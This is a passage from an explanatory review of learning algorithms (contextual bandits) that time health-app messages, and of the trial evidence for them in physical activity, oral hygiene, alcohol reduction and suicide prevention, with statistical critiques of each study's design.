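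Only three of the 11 earlier or ongoing studies in Armento Lee and colleagues' review compared messages chosen by a learning algorithm with random ones. Two are DIAMANTE and its pilot with 93 students. In the third, MyBehavior, 16 people got random suggestions first and the algorithm's suggestions afterwards, so any effect of learning can't be separated from other changes over time.

The HeartSteps trials compare moments when the app sends a message with moments when it doesn't, instead of comparing groups of users. In the first, a 42-day micro-randomised trial (MRT) with 37 adults, the app sent nothing at 40% of decision points, a walking suggestion at 30% and a suggestion to interrupt sitting at 30%. The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Researchers can use this design to test whether a suggestion gets people moving and whether the effect fades, as it did in this trial,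 but not whether people walk more over a whole day, since someone who walks at 2 pm may skip a walk at 5 pm.

Later HeartSteps trials used the bandit, but every participant got the same algorithm. The bandit still chose at random between sending and not sending, so researchers can estimate the effect of a suggestion. They can't tell from this whether people did better than they would have with a fixed 40% chance of getting one.

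### The Oralytics trials

The first Oralytics trial had the same design, with the bandit choosing messages for all 79 participants. Its main aim, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *micro randomized trial to optimize digital oral health behavior change interventions*, was to find out whether a prompt improves brushing soon afterwards. Trella and colleagues left that analysis to a later paper, which does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. The evidence so far covers only what the algorithm learned.

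A randomised trial of the Oralytics app aims to enrol 230 adults from three community dental services in California, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*. Everyone gets an electric toothbrush and the usual instructions for two weeks, then half also get the app for 19 weeks. The main outcome is the change in how often and how long people brush. According to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a later copy of the entry, the trial began in January 2026, is enrolling by invitation and should finish in September 2027.

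The app provides feedback, education and small rewards as well as prompts chosen by an algorithm. If the app group brushes better, the trial won't show whether the algorithm's learning contributed, because no group gets the same app with random prompts.

| Trial | People | No-message group | Random-message group | Fixed-rule group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 7,711 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DIAMANTE | 168 | Weekly question only | Yes | No |
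| REINFORCE | 60 | Yes | No | No |
| HeartSteps, first trial | 37 | No, but silent moments | No, but everyone got random suggestions | No |
| HeartSteps, with bandit | 91 | No, but silent moments | No | No |
| Oralytics, first trial | 72 | No, but silent moments | No | No |
| Oralytics, randomised trial | 230 planned | Yes | No | No |

### Why a bandit's data break ordinary confidence intervals

A bandit collects more data on the options that have done well so far, which distorts the averages. An ordinary trial avoids this distortion because its results do not affect how much data the team collects on each option.

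Suppose Owen has a 50% chance of keeping to his limit on any evening, with or without a message. His app sends a message on the first evening. If he keeps to his limit, it sends another on the second evening, and if he doesn't, it never sends one again. When he succeeds on the first evening, his expected success rate over the two message evenings is 75%. When he fails, it stays at 0%. These cases are equally likely, so the expected average is 37.5%, although the true figure is 50%. The estimate is too low because the app collects more data after a success, which tends to bring a high average down, but none after a failure, when more data would tend to bring a low average up.

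Setting a minimum probability of sending a message reduces the problem. If the app sends the second message with a probability of 80% after a good evening and 20% after a bad one, the expected average rises to 42.5%. Inverse-probability weighting, which counts a message sent with a 20% chance five times, removes the rest of the bias. The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single run can give an impossible result. If the first evening goes badly but the app still sends a second message and it goes well, the estimate is (0 + 5)/2, or 250%.

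Weighted estimates become less erratic with more data, but a standard 95% interval also assumes that the estimates would form a bell curve over many repeats of the trial. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show that this assumption can fail even after thousands of decisions if the algorithm's model of the reward is wrong, or "misspecified". Health apps' models usually are, because a few sensor readings can't fully explain why someone goes for a walk.

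The example has two contexts, coded −4 and 1, and two actions. Action A gives an average reward of 0.5 in both contexts and action B gives 0.08, so A is better in both. But the model assumes that an action's reward equals the context multiplied by a slope, so if it predicts a positive reward for an action in one context, it must predict a negative reward in the other.

Suppose that, early on, the algorithm happens to try A mostly in context −4. It fits a slope that predicts 0.5 there and −0.125 in context 1, so it switches to B in context 1. B then looks good in context 1 and bad in context −4, and the algorithm keeps collecting data that seem to confirm its mistake. With different early luck, it settles on the opposite pattern. Guo and Xu ran an upper-confidence bandit 2,500 times for 10,000 decisions each, always giving each action at least a 1% chance. The runs split into two clusters,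 and the weighted estimates did not form a bell curve, although they did when a coin toss chose the actions.

Guo and Xu prove that confidence intervals based on weighted estimates become valid if each action's probability settles into a stable pattern as data build up. Bandits that ignore context can settle even without a correct model. To make settling more likely in bandits that use context, Guo and Xu recommend a fixed minimum probability and a smooth curve that turns the estimated benefit into a probability, so that a tiny change in the estimate can't switch an action on or off. Oralytics and MiWaves have both. An epsilon-greedy bandit that uses context, as in PEARL, has the minimum but can still switch abruptly between actions.

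The proofs for Guo and Xu's method assume that people respond in the same way throughout and that one message doesn't affect the response to the next. Habituation breaks both assumptions. The proofs also apply as the number of decisions grows very large, whereas an Oralytics participant has 140. The method is clearly better than ignoring the problem, but a team would still need to simulate its own trial to check whether the confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

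Comparing groups, as PEARL does, avoids most of these difficulties because participants are randomly assigned to the algorithm. The remaining difficulty is that a single model, trained on the whole bandit group, chose everyone's messages, so an early fluke could have affected all 1,993 people in the group. Armento Lee and colleagues warn that their standard errors may be too small for this reason. If the quality of the learned policy varied between repeats of the trial with a standard deviation of 50 steps, the standard error of the bandit's lead over the control group would rise from 84 to 98, and its p-value from 0.012 to about 0.03.

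### Checking whether personalisation is only chance

Charts of a learning algorithm's output are easy to over-interpret. *Did we personalize?* describes this problem in a HeartSteps trial with 91 users. For some of them, the algorithm's forecasts of how much a suggestion would help appeared to depend on how much their activity had recently varied, which would suggest that it had adapted to them. But if such a pattern appears by chance in 5% of users, about five of the 91 will show it even if the algorithm has learned nothing.

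*Did we personalize?* (2023) introduced a resampling method to check for this, and Trella and colleagues applied it to Oralytics. It works as follows:

1. Choose a situation, such as a morning on which someone has been brushing badly and did not open the app the day before.
2. After each weekly update in the real trial, divide the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit by the standard deviation of that estimate. For Owen, this figure was 0.5/0.71, or 0.7, after his first 4 messages.
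3. Build a simulator from the participants' data, and set the effect of a prompt in that situation to zero.
4. Run the whole trial in the simulator 500 times, with people joining on the same dates as in the real one, and calculate the same figure after each update.
5. Compare the real figures with the simulated ones. If many simulated trials produce a trend as strong as the real one, chance is enough to explain it.

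The simulated trials need to include the learning algorithm because it can turn chance results into a steady trend. Each update uses all the earlier data, so a fortnight of good results that occurred by chance affects every later estimate and changes which prompts people get.

Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations, including the three described earlier. The one where the apparent benefit was no larger than chance would produce involved poor brushers in the morning who had received many prompts and had not opened the app. In the real trial, the apparent benefit in this situation rose from update to update, which looked like learning, but the pattern was much the same in simulated trials in which prompts had no effect.

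The check depends on how realistic the simulator is. If real brushing varies more than simulated brushing, chance will produce stronger trends in the real trial than in the simulated ones, and some of them will look like learning. Testing 16 situations also makes it more likely that at least one will show a strong trend by chance. Even real learning may not help anyone much. The algorithm could be right that prompts work better in the evening, and participants might still brush no better than they would with random prompts.

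### Fading effects, missing people and narrow samples

In PEARL, the bandit's lead over both the control and random groups was about 30% smaller in month 2 than in month 1. Users may have become habituated to the messages. Armento Lee and colleagues also suggest that the reward counted only the next 24 hours, so the algorithm was not optimised to keep people interested. The decline may also be partly noise. In a separate model of daily steps, the bandit group's lead over the control group started at 208 steps and shrank by an estimated 0.6 steps a day, but the interval for that change ran from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2.

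An algorithm can also hide habituation. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a later HeartSteps trial, describes a bandit that sends fewer suggestions when someone stops responding. This is good for the user but leaves little data from the period when suggestions had stopped working, so an average over all the suggestions sent would overstate how well they work for someone who has used the app for months. Published results should therefore include the probabilities of sending a suggestion and the limits on burden, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends.

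People who leave a trial or stop wearing the tracker are often those whom the messages helped least. In PEARL, the missing data did not follow a purely random pattern. The analysis included 59% of the bandit group but only 55% of the control group, where 13.5% withdrew, probably in part because people who got no messages could guess their group. The difference is about 126 extra people in the bandit group. If their steps had increased by 1,000 a day more than everyone else's, they would account for about 63 of the 210 steps. Missing data could therefore explain a good part of the result, but probably not all of it.

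Smaller studies can be very selective about whose data they include. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyses ten people from a year-long HeartSteps trial. The researchers chose them because they had less than 40% missing data and enough variation within each day. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* uses data from the first HeartSteps trial but leaves out everyone who never interacted with the app, which reduces the sample from 37 people to 27. Both choices make sense for testing a statistical method, but the results describe people who kept using the app.

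The people who join may also differ from those a health service wants to reach. In PEARL, 86% of the participants analysed were women, and all participants analysed already owned a Fitbit. Results can also vary with where participants are recruited. In DIAMANTE's bandit group, people recruited through public clinics gained 6.0 steps a day, compared with 2.3 for those recruited online. Among the online recruits, the bandit group's gain was not significantly larger than the other groups' gains.

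## Alcohol programmes

Much of the harm from drinking comes from a few evenings a week. In *Leveraging Mobile Phone Sensors, Machine Learning, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bae, Suffoletto and colleagues (2023) collected reports of 122 binges from 75 young adults in Pittsburgh. A binge meant at least four drinks on one occasion for a woman and five for a man. Of these binges, 108 fell on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday. This exaggerates the pattern, because the team asked people only about the two days of the week on which they usually drank most. Even so, a bandit learning what works on risky evenings may get only two or three useful decision points a week. About half of the binges had also begun before 6 pm, the time when Owen's app makes its decision.

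A late message is less useful because its reader may be drunk. Alcohol impairs typing, swiping and balance enough that researchers can estimate blood alcohol from phone tasks, so Owen is unlikely to write a careful plan after four pints, and he may agree to something in the app that he would not choose sober. Bae and colleagues expect plans to be harder to change as the evening approaches, but a message can also come too early, because advice about resisting an urge may seem irrelevant hours before the urge comes.

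Drinking is also hard to measure because most alcohol apps rely on what users type in, whereas an electric toothbrush records brushing automatically. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction*, studied 19,233 users of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down. All had scored as excessive drinkers when they joined. About 62% recorded at least one alcohol-free day, but only 49% ever recorded a drink, so at least one user in eight recorded alcohol-free days and never a drink.

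Missing answers are also hard to interpret. In *The acceptability and feasibility of a mobile phone delivered brief intervention*, people in India who had tried a phone programme for hazardous drinking said that questions about the day's drinking were irrelevant on days when they hadn't drunk, so some didn't reply. An algorithm that counts missing replies as failures will penalise messages that preceded a sober evening, while one that ignores them will leave out some successes. Wrist sensors that detect alcohol could help, but only if people wear them. *Feasibility of mHealth Strategies to Promote Use of Wrist-Worn Alcohol Biosensors* (2025) is the protocol for a micro-randomised trial of ways to encourage that.

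### Drink Less: a message at 8 pm

Drink Less normally sends a message at 11 am asking users to fill in their drinks diary. Users also open the app unprompted in the evening, and the team thought this might be a better time to reach them. Bell, Garnett and colleagues tested an evening message in an MRT with 350 new users in early 2020 (*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, 2023). At 8 pm each day for 30 days, the app had a 40% chance of sending nothing, a 30% chance of sending the standard message and a 30% chance of sending one of 30 new messages. Each new message gave a reason to use a particular feature, for example "Recording if-then plans can help you drink less". The main outcome was whether the user opened the app before 9 pm.

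| Share of days on which users opened the app | No message | Standard message | New message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 8 pm and 9 pm | 3.6% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| By 8 pm the next day | 28.0% | 34.2% | 35.1% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the team found that a message made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour (95% interval 2.9 to 4.3). *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2025) re-analyses the same data and gives an odds ratio of 3.89, a similar result on a different scale. A message raised the chance of opening the app by about 9 percentage points in the first hour but by less than 7 by the next evening, so roughly a quarter of the extra opens came from people who would have opened the app later anyway.

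The new wording made no clear difference. The team analysed the 30 new messages together, so one of them could still be much better than the rest, or suit some users and not others.

Every message in the MRT went out at 8 pm, so Bell and colleagues could not compare the effect at different hours. They found no significant fading of the effect over the month, but they had planned to recruit 1,200 users to detect it and recruited only 350. Their interval for the daily change is compatible with the relative effect halving by day 30 or rising by about 40%. Given the habituation in HeartSteps, it would be unwise to treat the non-significant result as evidence that people don't tire of the messages.

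The team also randomised 121 people to the standard 11 am message every day and 98 to no messages. The median time before users stopped using the app for at least a week was 11 days with the standard message, 11 days in the MRT and 7 days with no messages. The differences were not significant, though these groups too were much smaller than planned. A message clearly gets people to open the app that evening, but it may not keep them using it for the month.

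This trial cannot show whether the messages reduced drinking, because Bell and colleagues judged the diary entries too noisy to use as an outcome. Many entries were missing, and some users filled in several days at once.

### What a bandit would learn from app opens

Two teams have used the Drink Less data to estimate how a bandit would have performed. Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BFTS*, combined Thompson sampling with a reward model made of many small decision trees, which can capture thresholds and combinations that a linear model misses. They replayed the trial night by night and let the algorithm learn only when its choice matched what the app had sent. They estimate that its final policy would raise the chance that a user opens the app by 38% compared with the trial's random messages.

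The raw figures suggest that this gain came mostly from sending more messages, not from personalisation. Users on the random schedule opened the app on only about 9.0% of nights because it sent nothing on 40% of them. A 38% increase brings that to 12.5%. Users opened the app on 12.6% of the nights when they got a message, so sending one every night would have done about as well. The reward included no penalty for burdening users, so the algorithm had little reason to send fewer messages. The tree model outperformed the best linear bandit by 1.5%.

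Liu, Deliu and colleagues (2023), in *Thompson sampling for zero-inflated count outcomes*, used the number of screens a user viewed between 8 pm and 9 pm as the reward. Because most of these counts are zero, the team tried models designed for counts, with a separate policy for each user. In simulations lasting more than 200 nights, the count models eventually did better than a simple linear model, but the linear model did better at first and was still ahead of one of the count models after about 40 nights. The median user in the real trial had left by day 11, so the more complex models would do better only after most users had left. A count model also did better on the real data, but Liu and colleagues warn that 30 days may be too short for a reliable estimate.

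### The trial of the whole app

A much larger trial measured drinking itself. Oldham, Beard and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*, randomised 5,602 people to the app or to a National Health Service web page of alcohol advice. About 80% reported their weekly drinking six months later. A UK unit is 8 grams of pure alcohol, and official advice is to drink no more than 14 units a week.

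The main analysis assumed that the fifth of participants who didn't answer the survey were still drinking as much as at the start. In this analysis, the app group cut down by 0.98 units a week more than the web-page group (95% interval −0.70 to 2.67), which is not a significant difference. A second planned analysis estimated the missing answers from other information about each person and gave a difference about twice as large, 2.00 units (0.24 to 3.76). The first assumption is probably too pessimistic, but the second analysis could be too generous if people who had gone back to heavy drinking avoided the survey.

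Everyone in the app group had access to the whole app, including its diary, goals and planning tools, and no other group had the same app with messages chosen differently. Neither result is therefore evidence for or against personalised messages.

### RationAI: a trained network for veterans

In *Reducing alcohol consumption in UK armed forces veterans*, Leightley, Williamson and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing an algorithm that chooses messages about drinking. They added a system called RationAI to DrinksRation, an app designed with the British armed forces community. For 12 weeks, some veterans got messages that RationAI had chosen as well as generic ones, while others got only generic ones.

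RationAI first builds a "persona" for each user, a summary of the past 28 days. It covers units drunk, alcohol-free days, goals met, app use, and weekly answers about depression, anxiety and loneliness, as well as age, gender and military service. It also includes the change since the previous week for most of these figures. If someone uses the app too little to produce a persona, the system sends generic messages.

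A deep Q-network then turns the persona into a choice of message category. This is a neural network that estimates, for each possible action, the total reward that would follow from taking it now and choosing well afterwards. The team trained it before launch on records from earlier users, simulated users and examples that the researchers had put together, covering more than 8,000 drinking patterns. The training used a points system:

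- 1 to 10 points if a user responded to a message, for instance by opening the app within an hour or completing a goal;
- 10 to 20 points if weekly drinking fell or alcohol-free days increased;
- a loss of 5 to 10 points if the user ignored several notifications, drank more or changed drinking pattern.

The points system gives drinking only slightly more weight than responses to messages. Suppose that Martin, an invented veteran, opens the app after three messages in a week, earning 5 points each time, but drinks more than the week before, losing 10. His total is 5. If he instead ignores the messages, losing 5, and drinks less, gaining 10, his total is also 5. A network trained on these totals would treat the two weeks as equally good, although Martin's doctor would prefer the week in which he drank less.

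The team froze the network once the app was live, so its estimates never changed. Message choices still varied somewhat, because an epsilon-greedy rule picked some messages at random, less often over time, and Thompson sampling adjusted the chance of each type of message according to how effective it seemed. The researchers also wrote rules to keep certain types of message from appearing together.

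### How far RationAI is a contextual bandit

Like a contextual bandit, RationAI's network uses the context to pick an action, but it does not learn from the results. It also counts future rewards, with a discount rate between 0.7 and 0.95 instead of a bandit's 0. It is a fixed policy from full reinforcement learning. A veteran's messages could still change as his persona changed, but they could also do so under a rule that an expert wrote by hand.

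The Thompson sampling layer may be a real bandit, but Leightley and colleagues do not explain which responses it learned from, how often it updated or whether it used the persona. If it didn't use the persona, it was a bandit without context, which would learn the most effective type of message overall but not the best one for a particular user on a particular day. MiWaves more clearly learns during use, but it deals with cannabis.

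Freezing the network lets a team test it on thousands of made-up personas before launch and check every choice. But a frozen network can't correct its mistakes. If the simulated users liked frequent messages more than real veterans do, the network would keep making choices based on the simulated preferences.

### Did RationAI reduce drinking?

The team estimated the average number of units that people in each group drank each week:

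| Week | Personalised | Generic | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.08 | 31.24 | −0.2 | 0.888 |
| 2 | 25.25 | 27.81 | −2.6 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 20.87 | 25.62 | −4.8 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 17.83 | 20.91 | −3.1 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 14.21 | 18.20 | −4.0 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 13.20 | 15.17 | −2.0 | 0.392 |

Both groups roughly halved their drinking. This is weak evidence for the app, because the study included only people who were drinking more than 14 units a week at the start. People tend to join such programmes when their drinking is unusually high, so it might have fallen anyway. The personalised group did better in every week, but by week 12 the difference was not significant. The published intervals imply that the true difference in week 12 could be anything from about 6.5 units in favour of personalisation to 2.6 units against it.

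With 12 weekly comparisons, a cautious correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. None of the published values meets this threshold, so the weeks reported as significant are weaker evidence than they appear. The p-value for week 3 is also inconsistent with the rest of the table. A difference of 4.8 units with the published intervals should give a p-value far below 0.001, not 0.041, so at least one of those figures is wrong. If the intervals are right, week 3 would pass the correction.

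Even a reliable difference would not show that personalisation caused it, because the personalised group got 47.7 notifications on average and the generic group 16.3. Both groups received about 16 generic messages, and the personalised group received about 31 others. Leightley and colleagues describe the extra messages as a deliberate part of the intervention and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of sending more messages. Generic reminders at the same rate might have worked just as well.

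The groups may also have differed from the start. The team assigned people by their order of sign-up, following a sequence set in advance, instead of randomising them. Strict alternation would have put about 1,060 of the 2,120 eligible people in each group, but the generic group had 1,218 and the personalised group 902. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce such an uneven split. Recruitment ran from May 2020 to July 2021, so if the sequence favoured one group in some months, the two groups would have gone through different stages of the pandemic. The groups had similar average ages and drank similar amounts in week 1, but this comparison covers only those who stayed.

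### Who was left in the RationAI analysis

The analysis included only people who had at least three interactions with the app in each of at least six of the 12 weeks. Leightley and colleagues report that this removed 559 people from the generic group and 833 from the personalised group. Those numbers can't be right, because removing 833 of the 902 people in the personalised group would leave 69, and the team analysed 343. If the two figures were swapped, they would match the group sizes in the analysis, since 1,218 minus 833 is 385 for the generic group and 902 minus 559 is 343 for the personalised group.

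With the figures swapped, 38% of the personalised group stayed long enough to be included in the analysis, compared with 32% of the generic group. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap. The extra messages may have kept people in the programme, which would be useful. But the comparison of drinking is less fair, because the messages helped determine who was included.

If the personalised group had kept people at the generic group's rate, it would have had about 285 people in the analysis, or 58 fewer. If those 58 drank 10 units a week less than the others in their group, they would account for 1.7 of the 2.0 units separating the groups at week 12. If they drank 10 units more, the analysis would understate the benefit by 1.7 units. We can't tell from the published data which is closer to the truth. It would have helped to survey all 2,120 people at week 12, whether or not they still used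 the app. Such surveys reached about 80% of participants in the Drink Less trial.

*Effect of the MyDéfi Smartphone Application on Binge Drinking Among University Students* (2025) is the protocol for a French trial with 628 students. The team will randomly assign students to receive either feedback based on their drinks diaries or generic feedback, with the same number of messages in both groups. It will also measure phosphatidylethanol, a substance that forms in the blood after drinking, so the result won't depend entirely on what students report.

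### Predicting a binge hours ahead

Bae and colleagues tried to find the right moment for a message without asking users anything during the day. Their app collected phone data on location, movement, calls and screen use for 14 weeks, while participants reported their drinking by text. The best model, which combined many decision trees, distinguished binges, lighter drinking and days without drinking with 95% accuracy on weekends, three hours before drinking began, and 94.3% on weekdays, six hours before. A model that used only the day of the week was right about 61% of the time.

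With three hours' notice, Owen's app could reach him before his first drink. But its predictions would probably be much less accurate for a new user. The team split the data into 15-minute windows and randomly assigned 80% of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, so windows from the same person and the same afternoon could end up in both. If the model learned in training that a phone at a certain spot at 3.15 pm belonged to someone who later binged, it could easily classify the 3.30 window. Latitude and longitude were among its most influential inputs. It would be fairer to train the model on some people and test it on others.

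The team's choice of prediction times may also have made the task easier. For days without drinking, it picked a random time between 6 pm and midnight, whereas about half of the binges had begun earlier in the day. Time of day was the most influential input, perhaps partly because of this difference. The team also discarded 414 of 1,168 reports because too much phone data was missing, often location data. An app that relied on the model would have no forecast on such days, including days when a user had switched off location tracking.

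The study did not test whether a message sent in response to a forecast would prevent a binge, and a high risk score alone can't show that. The forecast may be most useful as one of a bandit's inputs, with the app randomly deciding whether to send a message on high-risk days to test whether messages help.

### Timing and tailoring without a bandit

A team can also build the weekly pattern of drinking into a fixed schedule. *Ecological momentary assessments and interventions for youth substance use across clinical settings* (2026), a systematic review, describes a trial of 765 people aged 18 to 25 recruited in emergency departments. Each Thursday for 12 weeks, one group got a text asking about their weekend plans, then feedback that either supported a low-risk plan or encouraged them to reconsider. Each Sunday they reported the most drinks they had had and got more feedback. At three months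 they were more likely than the control group to report no binges. They also reported fewer drinks per weekend over the 12 weeks than a group that got the questions without feedback.

This schedule needs no sensors or learning, and it reaches people before they start drinking. A bandit should have to outperform this kind of rule, because one that learned only that Thursdays matter would have taken months to reproduce what the designers already knew.

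Tailoring does not always reduce drinking. *Effects, Acceptability, and Use* (van Keulen, Voogt and colleagues, 2026) tested What Do You Drink, a 17-week Dutch app for people aged 16 and over who drank excessively. The app applied fixed rules to people's daily reports of drinking, mood, motivation and confidence to choose exercises for sessions that were weekly at first and then less frequent. The control group only answered questions. Both groups drank less over time, but the app had no significant effect on drinking after the first week. Motivation and confidence to drink less were higher in the intervention group for up to 25 weeks.

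Dropout makes even the first week's result doubtful. Of 4,795 eligible people, 4% remained at week 33. The main analysis included only the 1,767 who completed the first week of daily reports. In the control group 44% did so, compared with 30% in the intervention group. Heavier drinkers were more likely to leave in that week. The analysis compares each person's drinking with their own starting level, which removes part of the resulting bias, but the people who stayed with the more demanding version may also have been more determined to cut down.

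The tailored sessions adapted what the app offered each week but were not designed to reach people just before they drank, so the trial is better evidence about tailored content than about timing. It also shows how quickly a learning algorithm could run out of data. A bandit that relied on the same daily reports would have learned mostly from lighter drinkers who were willing to keep answering, and would have based its choices for the heaviest drinkers largely on other people's data.

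## Suicide-prevention programmes

Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours, but most therapy comes in weekly sessions with little contact in between. Kate Bentley of Massachusetts General Hospital summarised the evidence in *Timely and Adaptive Strategies to Optimize Suicide Prevention Interventions*, a 2024 webinar held by the US National Institute of Mental Health. In one EMA study, 94% of participants changed their ratings of suicidal thoughts by more than one standard deviation over a few hours. In another study, about two thirds of the steps people took in planning an attempt came within 12 hours of it. Risk is especially high in the weeks after someone leaves a psychiatric hospital. A phone message could reach people at such times, so suicide prevention seems a natural use for a JITAI, though it is much less suited to a bandit.

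### Why attempts can't be the reward

About 20% of adolescents who leave a psychiatric hospital have a suicide-related event, such as an attempt or readmission, within three months (Czyz, Koo and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning*). Suppose an app decides once a day whether to message each of 100 such adolescents. Over 90 days it would make 9,000 decisions and record about 20 events. If it sent messages on half of the days, and those days had a third fewer events, we would expect about 8 events on days with a message and 12 on days without. Even if the messages had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. The algorithm would therefore learn very little from these events, and only after people had come to harm.

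A suicide-related event can also mean that a message helped. Suppose a message persuades Leah, a patient who has just left hospital, to go to an emergency department. Researchers usually count an emergency visit for suicide risk as a suicide-related event, so the algorithm would receive the same penalty as if the message had made her worse.

Trials of whole programmes have the same shortage of events. HealthDay's *Suicide-Specific Therapy App Effectively Cuts Suicidal Behavior in High-Risk Inpatients* (2025) describes a trial that gave 266 hospital patients either an app with suicide-focused therapy or a control app. The headline overstates the result. According to *Smartphone App Designed For Therapeutic Intervention Reduces Repeated Suicide Attempts* (2025), the app did not affect the time until an attempt, but it reduced repeat attempts among patients who had attempted suicide before.

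A bandit would therefore have to learn from something more frequent, such as a rating of distress or a report of using a coping skill. But because urges change quickly, a very high rating tends to fall without any help. Suppose that when Leah rates her urge at 8 out of 10, her rating falls to an average of 5 within half an hour without any message. An app that always sent a message after a rating of 8 would record an average drop of three points, even if the messages did nothing.

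These rewards also depend on people answering surveys. In the NIMH webinar, Randy Auerbach reported that adolescents at high risk answered only about half of their surveys, but that missing answers were unrelated to how unwell they were. Leslie Adams, who studies suicide risk among young Black men, found that missing answers sometimes indicated low mood. If Adams's finding holds more widely, an algorithm that ignores missing answers will learn least about the days when people feel worst.

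### Rules and random draws

As of December 2026, no suicide-prevention programme appears to have used a contextual bandit to choose its messages. Tauseef, Coppersmith and colleagues wrote in *A call to integrate menstrual cycle influences into just-in-time adaptive interventions* (December 2024) that no studies of such an intervention for suicidality had been published. The main trials since then use fixed rules, random draws or both, and their descriptions include no algorithm that learns which message to send.

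| Trial | People | How the system decides | Status in registry copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot after discharge | 87 adults | Rule, then random draw | Finished |
| Larger MRT after discharge | 185 adults planned | Random draw after each survey | Recruiting |
| Messages and extra sessions (NCT06764108) | 360 adults planned | Rule, then random draw | Not yet recruiting in April 2026 |
| ViraBrite | 20 planned | Rule, within an MRT | Closed to new participants |
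| ViraSafe | 100 aged 13–24 planned | Rule | Not yet recruiting |

Bentley's team ran the pilot with adults who had been in hospital because of suicide risk. Before leaving, each participant made a safety plan listing personal coping strategies and people to contact in a crisis. For the next 28 days, their phones prompted them six times a day to rate their suicidal urge and intent. When someone reported a raised level, the system randomly either did nothing or sent a short series of messages suggesting a way to cope. Half an hour later, it asked what they had done and how they felt.

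The messages had a small but significant effect on the use of coping strategies, and those based on the person's own safety plan had a larger effect than general advice. Suicidal urges and intent fell, but not significantly. A bandit rewarded for coping would therefore have had differences between messages to learn from, but nobody yet knows whether using these strategies more leads to fewer suicide attempts.

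The pilot also shows how little data a bandit would have. Participants completed about 5,700 surveys, and about 9% led to a random draw, which makes roughly 510 draws among about 57 people. That is about nine draws per person, compared with 140 decision points per person in Oralytics, and there were nine sets of messages to compare. Pooling data across participants would help, but Ryberg, Diep and colleagues (2026) found in *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* that suicidal thoughts after discharge vary substantially between people.

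A larger MRT at the same hospital randomises participants after every survey, not only after those with worrying answers, and matches the support to the person's current level of suicidal thoughts, according to Veeva's *Just-in-time Interventions for Reducing Short-term Suicide Risk*. FindATrial's *Interventions to reduce short-term suicide risk after hospitalization* lists a planned enrolment of 185.

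MedPath's *Multimodality Adaptive Intervention for Post-Inpatient Hospitalization Suicide Risk Reduction* describes a planned trial (NCT06764108) that combines quick decisions about messages with weekly decisions about further support. All 360 adults will make a safety plan and monitor their thoughts by phone for four weeks. One group will do only that. In the other, people who report suicidal thoughts may be randomly chosen to get coping messages. Each week the team will also identify those who are not improving enough and randomly offer them either a session with a clinician or a short online exercise, up to three times.

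The main outcome is a suicide-related event within four weeks, including emergency visits and readmissions. Even with this broad definition, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect. If 20% of the monitoring group had an event, detecting a fall to 10% would take about 196 people in each group, and an even split gives 180. The groups also differ in more than the messages. According to Syfrah (2025), a trial directory, people in the monitoring group answer one survey a day, while those in the message group get extra surveys at random times. If answering questions helps in itself, the measured effect of the whole package will include that benefit. Randomising messages within the message group will give a cleaner test of the messages, but only of their effect on coping and suicidal thoughts over the next hour or so.

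### BRITE, ViraBrite and ViraSafe

BRITE is a safety-planning app for young people. The company Ksana Health has added BRITE's content to Vira, a platform that also collects phone data on language use, sleep, activity and screen time. The new version sends safety-plan material when a person's distress rises.

Ksana Health first tested this in ViraBrite, a four-week micro-randomised trial at the University of Pittsburgh that began in July 2025. PlainTrial's *Optimizing a Just-in-time Adaptive Intervention for Suicide Safety Planning in Adolescents* lists a target of 20 participants and an expected finish in February 2026. If each participant is randomised once a day, the trial would produce 560 randomisations, compared with the 7,770 planned for 37 people in the first HeartSteps study. A trial of this size may be enough to find faults in the prompts, but not to show reliably when they help.

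The next trial will compare ViraSafe, the combined app, with the original BRITE for three months. MedPath's *BRITE 2.0* lists 50 people in each group, all with a recent suicide attempt or serious suicidal thoughts. Both groups will make a safety plan with a clinician, and clinicians can also schedule their own reminders in ViraSafe. The entry gives a start date of February 2026 but lists the trial as not yet recruiting.

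The main outcome is engagement, which the team plans to measure differently in the two groups. For ViraSafe it includes tapping on the app's notifications, while for BRITE it includes ratings and edits to coping skills. ViraSafe could therefore score higher because it sends more notifications to tap. Suicide risk is a secondary outcome, and 100 people are too few to show a difference in attempts unless it is very large.

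### Predicting risk from phone surveys

The rules in these trials respond to what people report now, but other researchers have tried to forecast suicidal thoughts. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* (Melia, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies with 4,398 participants. The models had an average AUC between 0.74 and 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case with suicidal thoughts higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between 72% and 77% of positive predictions were correct.

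Czyz and colleagues built one of the better models from the evening surveys of 78 adolescents who had just left hospital. It predicted suicidal thoughts the next day with an AUC of 0.86, using hopelessness, feeling like a burden, confidence in not acting on the thoughts, and how long the thoughts had lasted. Without duration, the AUC fell to 0.78, so the model was accurate partly because people who have such thoughts one day often have them the next. The test was stricter than the one for the binge-drinking model described earlier, because the team kept each person's days entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

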